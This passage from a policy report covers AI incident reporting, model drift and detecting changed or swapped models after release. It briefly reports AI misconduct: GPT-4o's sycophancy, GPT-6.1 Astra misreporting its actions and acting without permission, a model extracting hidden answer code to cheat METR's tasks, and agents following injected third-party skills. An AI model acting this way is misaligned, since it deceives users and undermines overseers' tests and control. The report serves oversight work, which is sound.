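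Crash data can lead to a recall within months. NHTSA identified 16 crashes of cars with Avride's automated driving system. In many of them, the car had changed lanes into another vehicle or failed to slow down for one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026, and a recall covering 223 vehicles followed on 20 August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026).

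### Waymo and the school buses

The order defines a crash as a physical impact. A company therefore does not have to report that its robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus while children were crossing the road, as long as the car hit nothing.

In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta passed a bus that was letting children off, and someone filmed it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other incidents had probably occurred. In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass illegally, and by early December the school district had documented 19 cases involving Waymo cars.

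Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

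Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo had already sent new software to all the cars, so none had to go back to a garage, but the recall put the defect on the public record.

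The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described one from January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone could have missed this failure, because the software had stopped correctly and the assistant made the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so it isn't obvious that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers.

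By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if someone catches the violation.

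Almost all the early evidence in this case came from television and the cameras on the buses. The reporting system works much better when a Waymo car hits someone. On 23 January 2026, one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

### Medical devices

A crash is easy to recognise, but when a patient is harmed, it is often unclear whether an AI device contributed. If software fails to mark a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient may not find out for a year. Even then, the miss does not prove that the software is faulty, because a product known to miss 5% of tumours will miss some even when it is working as intended.

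Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) described problems that might be related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide.

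In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on AI devices that the agency had authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the existing system is not good enough to assess whether these devices are safe and effective. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports, though others probably failed too. The reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which suit a broken pump better than software that has gradually become less accurate for older patients.

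### Why counts mislead

Suppose that officials compare two products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Uses | 20 million | 1 million |
| Reports per million uses | 2 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that the company reports | 10% | 80% |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 20 | 12.5 |

Judging by the reports alone, A looks five times safer than B. But the actual rate is

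incidents per use = reports / (uses × share of incidents reported),

so A is in fact 1.6 times as dangerous. An official who ranked the products by reports would investigate B, whose developer is more open and whose product is safer. If this happened often, B's developer would have a good reason to report less.

The first crash data collected under NHTSA's reporting order covered about ten months to May 2022 and contained 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas. Teslas can send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so its data alone cannot give a crash rate, even if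 every company reports every crash.

Officials can estimate what share of incidents a company reports by comparing its reports with a second source. Suppose a company reports 40 injuries, hospital records show 30, and 12 injuries appear in both. The company reported 12 of the 30 injuries in the hospital records, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all injuries, there were about 100 in total. This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, and it is too low if both mostly pick up the worst injuries. In the Waymo case, the cameras on Austin's buses provided a second source.

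### Why discrimination goes unreported

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool can count, but someone has to notice it first. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women. Of every 100 women who apply, 85 are rejected. About five of them would have been selected at the men's rate, but none of the 85 can tell whether she is one of the five.

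Reporting therefore depends on audits like those in the previous section. A developer will probably never "become aware" of an incident if it doesn't compare results by group, but making that comparison may oblige it to report itself. It also has to judge whether a gap in selection rates is unlawful, because not every gap is. Few companies are likely to conclude that they have broken the law and then tell the authorities within 15 days.

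For discrimination, regulators would do better to require regular figures from every employer that uses such a tool than to wait for incident reports.

### The case for an independent investigator

Companies and regulators both have reasons to prefer some explanations of an incident over others. Britain's AI Security Institute both ran and investigated the July 2026 evaluation in which models acted against real people. It published a lot of useful detail, but it had an interest in whether people blamed the model or the test.

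The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a US National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as one of its models. The NTSB is separate from the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. It has no power to enforce safety rules, but transport companies typically adopt its recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Companies take part in its investigations because they know their own technology best. Waymo and the Austin school district are parties to the investigation of the school-bus incidents in Austin.

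Investigators need people to speak openly, and people are less likely to do so if they could be fired or sued for what they say. US law therefore keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though the facts it gathers can generally still be used. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential scheme for pilots and other aviation staff to report near misses and other safety problems. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

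Victims may object that this protects the people who harmed them. A company could also report an incident mainly to gain immunity. The American compromise seems reasonable for AI because the board would explain what happened, while regulators and courts would use evidence they had obtained themselves to decide who was responsible.

The nearest American precedent in software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022. The board published a highly critical report on Microsoft's security in 2024, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A board for AI would therefore need a law that protects its independence and lets it demand evidence. It would also need companies to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its logs, because investigators may otherwise be unable to reproduce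 what the system did.

Investigations can also be slow. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. In that time, an AI developer may replace its model several times. Publishing early findings would help, and the NTSB released its preliminary account of the school-bus case in less than six weeks. Existing boards can investigate AI in cars and aircraft, so the case for a new one is strongest for incidents involving general-purpose models, which no transport board covers.

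### Public incident databases

Anyone can look up past failures in public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which has collected cases since 2020, mostly from the news. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds news reports automatically. It has also developed a common reporting format, and the EU wants to align its own approach with that format, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. A shared format would make it easier to recognise the same failure in two countries.

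Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. People used AI more that year and journalists wrote about it more, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became. Incident databases also over-represent famous companies and dramatic events, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus, while a wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news. Entries seldom include the model's version or logs, so readers often can't tell why an incident happened.

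Still, the databases are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody has tested for. They can also help officials check whether companies report what they should. If a newspaper describes a serious injury that was never reported to the regulator, the regulator can contact the company.

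## Why AI systems change after release

A test result or incident report describes one version of an AI system in one setting. If the developer replaces the model the next day, the result describes a product people no longer use. A result can also go out of date when the model stays the same but a company gives it new tools or starts using it on different people. The table lists the main kinds of change.

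| Change | Who knows about it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The developer | Different answers to the same questions, if someone keeps asking them |
| The system learns from new data or keeps a memory | The operator knows that it learns, but perhaps not what it has learned | Very little, since it may behave differently for each user |
| A company changes the instructions, tools or data sources around the model | The company that made the change | New features, but rarely the instructions or permissions |
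| The system meets different people or cases | The deployer, if it checks | Little without the deployer's records |
| Users adapt to the system | Often nobody at first | Some of it, through surveys and public forums |
| Another company retrains the model | That company, but not always the original developer | Very little, unless the company publishes the new version |
| The system's decisions alter the data it later receives | Often nobody | Almost nothing, unless someone checks cases that the system passed over |

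### Updates by the developer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

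OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several signals to decide which answers to reward when training a model. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

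The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests. The small group of users who tried it also liked it, which is unsurprising because people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company did not announce it because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users could notice that ChatGPT had changed, but only OpenAI knew what it had done. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat sycophancy as a reason to stop a launch.

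In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was less lazy than its predecessor, but less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Anyone who had tested GPT-6 Astra and assumed that version 6.1 would be at least as safe would have been wrong.

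### An early dispute about GPT-4

Outsiders can detect an update by asking the same questions again, but the result is easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which a safety official might count as an improvement.

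*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that readers who took the study as proof of GPT-4's decline were confusing behaviour with ability. A model gets its abilities from months of expensive initial training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour with *fine-tuning*, which is cheaper further training. The first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. When the critics added composite numbers, they found that neither the March nor the June version of GPT-4 could really tell the two apart. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

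The 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only 50%. The 84% score may still be compatible with the critics' results, because they had picked composites with no factor below 30. Most composites have a small factor that is easy to spot, and the March version could probably handle those but not the harder ones.

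The revised figures also support the critics' main point. Chen and colleagues had told the models to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%, so most of the decline came from the June version no longer following the instruction. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were generally getting better or worse.

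The distinction between behaviour and ability may not matter much to people who rely on a product. The critics accepted that software built on GPT-4 could break when the model's behaviour changed. But the distinction does matter for dangerous abilities, because if fine-tuning has only taught a model not to use such an ability, later fine-tuning can bring it back.

### Systems that learn, remember or shape their own data

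Some systems change without anyone releasing a new version. The Dutch tax authority used one to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the design already reflected an assumed link between ethnicity and crime. The system then adjusted itself based on experience, with no meaningful human oversight, and it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. Families who lost their benefits fell behind on their rent and mortgages, and some lost their homes.

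A loop like this can also arise in a system that doesn't adjust itself. Suppose 5% of claims contain errors in each of two districts, and an office checks 200 claims in the first district and 100 in the second. It will find about 10 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If it uses those counts to plan next year's checks, it will again check twice as many claims in the first district, although the claims there are no worse. This will repeat every year until someone compares error rates instead of counts. If a program chose the claims within each district, the rates could be misleading too, and the office would need to check some claims at random.

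In medicine, a feedback loop can instead make correct predictions look wrong. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the hospital's records show a false alarm. A developer who retrained the model on those records would train it not to raise an alarm in the cases where it had helped most.

Memory makes changes harder to see, because the same model can behave differently for two users, and a tester with a new account sees neither behaviour. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, found that agents relied too heavily on their own memory and on what their tools returned. An attacker who planted a false note in an agent's memory could therefore affect its behaviour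 long after the agent had passed a test.

### New people and new cases

*Drift* is an unintended change over time in a system's inputs or performance. It often happens because the system is used on people or cases unlike those in its training data. A similar problem can appear on the first day of use, when a system moves from the developer's data to real cases.

Amsterdam took more care than most to avoid this. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Journalists later obtained the code and test results, and Lighthouse Reports published their analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background. The city still tested it for bias on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The model wrongly flagged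 people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases in which a Western national had needed investigation and less to those in which a non-Western national had. It did the reverse for cases that had needed no investigation. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, but the correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

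From June to August 2023 the city tested the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found a problem, but the number of investigations rose and they were hardly more likely to find one. In late November it announced that it would shelve the project.

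Part of the failure came from the training data. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while the city's staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on such cases tends to flag too many people, and the city could have fixed this by raising the score needed to flag someone. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. Some of it may have been chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

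Amsterdam reported in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. That finding came from before the pilot. During the pilot the model completely replaced the staff's screening, so nobody could check whether the comparison still held. Outsiders learned what had happened only because the city answered a records request and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

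### A hospital model away from home

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that predicts it, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. The usual score for such a model is how often it gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

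Epic reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with about 920,000 patients and found a combined score of 0.65. In one of those studies, scores at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reviews earlier tests, with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

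The model may never have worked as well at other hospitals as it did at Epic's three sites, so these figures do not show that it deteriorated. One possible reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent foresight may have come from doctors' suspicions. Patel and colleagues found that another Epic model, for patients who suddenly get worse, scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic's own figures imply. A regulator with only the company's figures could not have told which of the two models would perform as reported.

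In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version at four health systems that had fine-tuned it, and its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But fine-tuning had also produced four different versions of the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise the alarm at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. A test at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about the version used at another.

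Fine-tuning by customers is a wider problem. If a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it without telling the developer. Retraining can weaken the model's safeguards, even if the customer only wanted it to write better marketing copy.

### Users who adapt

People also change how they use a system. When the second version of Epic's model was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. Staff who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them, which doctors call alert fatigue. The model would then save fewer lives, even though it was as accurate as before. Its developer would see nothing unusual in the scores, so a regulator would have to look at how staff responded to the alarms.

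After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A flattering answer does little harm to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can do a lot of harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI can check its logs for this kind of change, while outsiders mostly have to ask users.

### Agents and their tools

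An AI *agent* is a system in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, such as editing files, sending emails or making payments. The deployer usually decides which tools the agent gets and what it may do without asking permission. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) argues that the model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether it can do harm. For example, a model that sometimes misreads instructions is much more dangerous if it can delete a database than if it can only read a calendar.

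Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that take action, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of these action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show how often agents called the tools, and the data leave out tools that companies keep private. However, anyone can repeat the method without asking a company for data. Stein's work on payment tools was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities.

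A tool can also bring in someone else's instructions. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested 13 models with risky "skills", which are third-party add-ons that tell an agent how to do a task. The researchers instructed the agents to put the user's goal above anything in the skill. When agents failed, it was often because they followed the skill too faithfully. A deployer who installs such an add-on may not think of it as a change to the AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that evaluation findings become incomplete when a system later gains tools or duties.

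Even the software that directs a model's steps, called a *scaffold*, can change its safety test scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models four safety tests, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

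The average hid much larger differences. On a test of sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Much of the effect probably arose because the scaffold often dropped the answer options from a multiple-choice test. Posing the same questions as open-ended ones shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, which Gringras attributes to the measurement and not to the models' underlying safety. Officials comparing scores from different years therefore need to know that the questions took the same form. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to help build the experiment, and an independent team should repeat it, but his advice to test each configuration separately seems sound.

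Results from realistic agent tasks also depend on how the test is set up. METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's measure of the model's ability depended heavily on how these attempts were counted. METR also thinks the wording of the test's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a company that gives the same model different instructions cannot assume it will cheat at the same rate.

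### Consequences for oversight

When a government approves an AI system after testing it, officials are not alerted when later changes make the test results unreliable. GPT-4o went through five major updates in about a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national register of advanced models, with developers asked to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. That schedule would limit paperwork, but it could have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was in use for less than a week. Drift is even harder to catch because developers have no release date to report.

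Responsibility, like the evidence, is split among several companies, so a system can become unfair even when each company did nothing wrong with its own part. Suppose that an update to a language model makes an employer's ranking software push older applicants down the list. The model's developer knows about the update, but it tested the model on general questions, not on this employer's applicants. The software company has not changed its code. The employer may notice that its shortlists look different, but it doesn't know why.

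The companies in the middle have complained about this for years. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways". OpenAI let customers stay on an older version, but according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, it kept each one for only a few months. A software company could delay the change and test for it, but not refuse it. A regulator who wants to know what happened to the older applicants would have to question all three companies and compare the date of the update with the date the shortlists changed.

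Forbidding companies to change an approved system would solve some of these problems, but it would also block repairs. OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o was itself a change, and if it had needed approval first, hundreds of millions of people might have had the flattering version for weeks. Many organisations have also been slow to replace the first version of the sepsis model, although Wong and colleagues found that the second performed better at all four health systems and at every alarm setting. In August 2025, about three years after the second version's release, more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Some may have good reasons, since the new version needs local testing and someone has to pay for it. But their patients have a less accurate model, and its performance still changes because patients and treatments change.

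## Detecting and approving changes after release

Governments can measure AI systems repeatedly after release or require companies to get approval before changing them. Requiring approval can stop a bad update before anyone uses it. But a system's performance can also drift because the patients or applicants it assesses have changed. Approval rules don't cover that kind of change, so officials need repeated measurement to catch it.

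### Continuous checking, step by step

Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot to answer questions about eligibility, and accepted before launch that about 2% of the answers would be wrong. To find out whether the chatbot gets worse, the office can take six steps:

1. Fix a baseline. The office records the failure rate it accepted and the exact version that achieved it, including the instructions and data sources. It should measure the rate on its own cases, because a developer's figures may not hold elsewhere, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.
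2. Choose a measure and an alarm level. Wrong advice is a better measure than users' ratings, because people may like a wrong answer. The office should choose the alarm level before it sees any results, so that nobody can raise it after a bad month.
3. Sample live cases. Staff check answers picked at random. Complaints are not enough, since people who wrongly hear that they are ineligible may never find out.
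4. Test whether the sample contains more failures than chance would explain.
5. Investigate any alarm. An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. The developer may have updated the model, people may be asking harder questions after a change in the law, or the staff who check the answers may have become stricter.
6. Correct the problem, for example by restoring the previous version or switching the chatbot off for some topics. The office then sets a new baseline and starts again.

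### Testing without constant false alarms

A standard statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the office runs such a test every week on fresh data, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52), and should expect two or three. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may not take a real alarm seriously.

The office could make each weekly test stricter, but it would then miss moderate increases, because each test uses only one week's answers. A *sequential test* carries the evidence over from one case to the next. Suppose the office fears that the failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer that staff check:

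- After a wrong answer, it multiplies the score by 2, because wrong answers are twice as likely at the feared rate.
- After a right answer, it multiplies the score by 0.98 (exactly 0.96/0.98), because right answers are slightly less likely at the feared rate.
- When the score reaches 20, it raises the alarm.

It takes about 34 right answers in a row to cancel one wrong answer. If the failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

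0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so on average the score does not grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the office keeps checking.

If the rate has doubled, the natural logarithm of the score rises with each answer by an average of

0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079.

The logarithm of the score has to reach ln 20, or about 3, so the alarm takes roughly 3/0.0079 = 380 cases on average. The true figure is slightly higher because the last wrong answer usually pushes the score past 20. An office that checks 100 answers a week would wait about four weeks.

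During a long good period, the score in this version sinks far below 1 and has to climb back before it can raise an alarm. After 1,000 answers at the 2% rate, a doubling of the rate would typically take about 1,200 more answers to detect. The usual solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart, and E. S. Page published it in 1954. Resetting removes the lifetime limit on false alarms, and in this example the office would get about one false alarm for every 3,300 answers.

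To check fairness, the office can keep a separate score for each group of users. But if it keeps ten scores without resetting them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 200 lowers that chance to at most 5%, but detecting a doubling then takes about 670 cases in each group, which may take years to collect for a small group.

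Rare failures are even harder to track in this way. If the approved failure rate is 2 in 100,000 and the monitoring is set to detect a rise to 4 in 100,000, it takes about 390,000 cases to trigger the alarm. When a failure could kill someone, it makes more sense to investigate each one than to wait for the statistics.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Staff can check a chatbot's answer within minutes, but many organisations wait much longer to learn whether a system was right. Suppose a lender grants 100 loans a month, learns after a year which borrowers have defaulted, and needs 380 cases to detect a doubled default rate. It takes about four months to grant that many loans and another year to learn the last outcomes, so the lender might not notice the change for 16 months.

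In the meantime, the lender can watch the system's inputs and outputs, such as applicants' incomes, the share of applications that the system approves and how often staff overrule it. A sudden shift in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system has got worse. The approval rate may rise because richer people have started to apply. The system can also get worse without any shift in these measures. In a recession, for example, borrowers who look the same on paper may default more often.

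Some outcomes are never reported, and these are usually not missing at random, so the gaps can hide a change instead of just delaying its detection. Suppose a hospital tool's failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and half of the patients it harms go to another hospital for treatment. The first hospital's records will still show a failure rate of about 2%. Thoroughly following up a small random sample of patients would give better evidence than incomplete records on everyone.

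### Detecting a changed model from outside

Outsiders can check whether a model has changed without the company's help by sending it questions through its public API, the interface that software uses to reach it. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they have to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to monitor 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights,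 which users might expect to stay the same. They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The researchers set a very high threshold for raising an alarm to limit false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. Checking one model every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI companies, returned the probabilities the method needs.

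*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The tester looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness turned down to the minimum, both tokens still appear if the tester repeats the prompt several times. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 live endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

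In laboratory tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, both methods scored about 0.9 on a common measure of accuracy. Given one altered and one unaltered model, they would therefore rate the altered one as more likely to have changed about 90% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the tester sets. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about nine false alarms a year for each endpoint.

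A related problem is checking whether a *relay*, a company that resells access to other companies' models, provides the model that the customer pays for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model picks from short lists, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often. The test repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from the official service. The researchers estimated the cost for four models, and the 250 requests came to less than five cents for each.

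For these four models, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. But the relay was serving the wrong model in 15 of the 16 situations that went into that average, so the test could have wrongly flagged almost 8% of honest relays and still scored 99.5%. The researchers had aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a regulator who ran the test every week would have the same problem as the benefits office.

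The test can also flag a relay that serves the right model with different settings. When Miao and colleagues made moderate changes to the instructions, such as asking for direct answers or a particular format, the test flagged a genuine DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time. A flag therefore isn't proof of fraud, though the customer may well want to know about such a change.

None of these methods can show whether a model has become more dangerous or less fair. They take few resources to run, so they are most useful for deciding when to repeat the more demanding tests.

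### Whether the audited model is the one people use

An audit is of little use if the company serves a different model from the one it gave the auditor. A company can do this innocently, for example by updating the model after the audit or switching to a compressed version at busy times, but it can also do it deliberately. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers had discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

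Substitution already appears to be common among unofficial resellers of AI models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical benchmark correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. Identity checks can be wrong, and poor performance can have other causes, but a researcher who used one of these services to test the safety of a named model may have tested a different model. The results cover three services in a poorly regulated market, so they do not show that the official developers also substitute models.

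Four remedies could help, and each covers a gap in the others.

A *version identifier* is a label that changes whenever the model, its instructions or its filters change. McKernon and colleagues point out that the US database of medical devices already records identifiers, models and versions. For an AI model, the identifier could include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the hash. A matching hash proves that the company still has the audited file, but not that its servers are using it.

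Inspectors can compare the live service with a fixed copy of the audited model. If the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy. For a closed model, the developer could keep a sealed copy and let inspectors send it questions, so the government would not have to store the weights.

Logs can record which version produced each answer, so an investigator can find out which one ranked a particular job applicant. The company writes the logs, so inspectors have to check some entries against the fixed copy. Suppose a company secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. If inspectors choose 50 logged answers at random, the chance that none came from the cheaper model is about 0.5% (0.9^50). The inspectors still have to recognise that model's answers, which can be difficult if the two models are similar.

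*Surprise checks* use ordinary accounts, without warning the company. The questions should look ordinary too, because a dishonest company could recognise audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Two hundred and fifty requests to pick a number or colour would be easy to spot. Inspectors can make such requests less obvious by spreading them over many accounts and mixing them with normal ones.

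Cryptography may eventually offer stronger proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noted that one such method took several minutes per proof, even for a fairly small model. That is far too slow for a busy service. Faster methods exist, but they require the company's cooperation.

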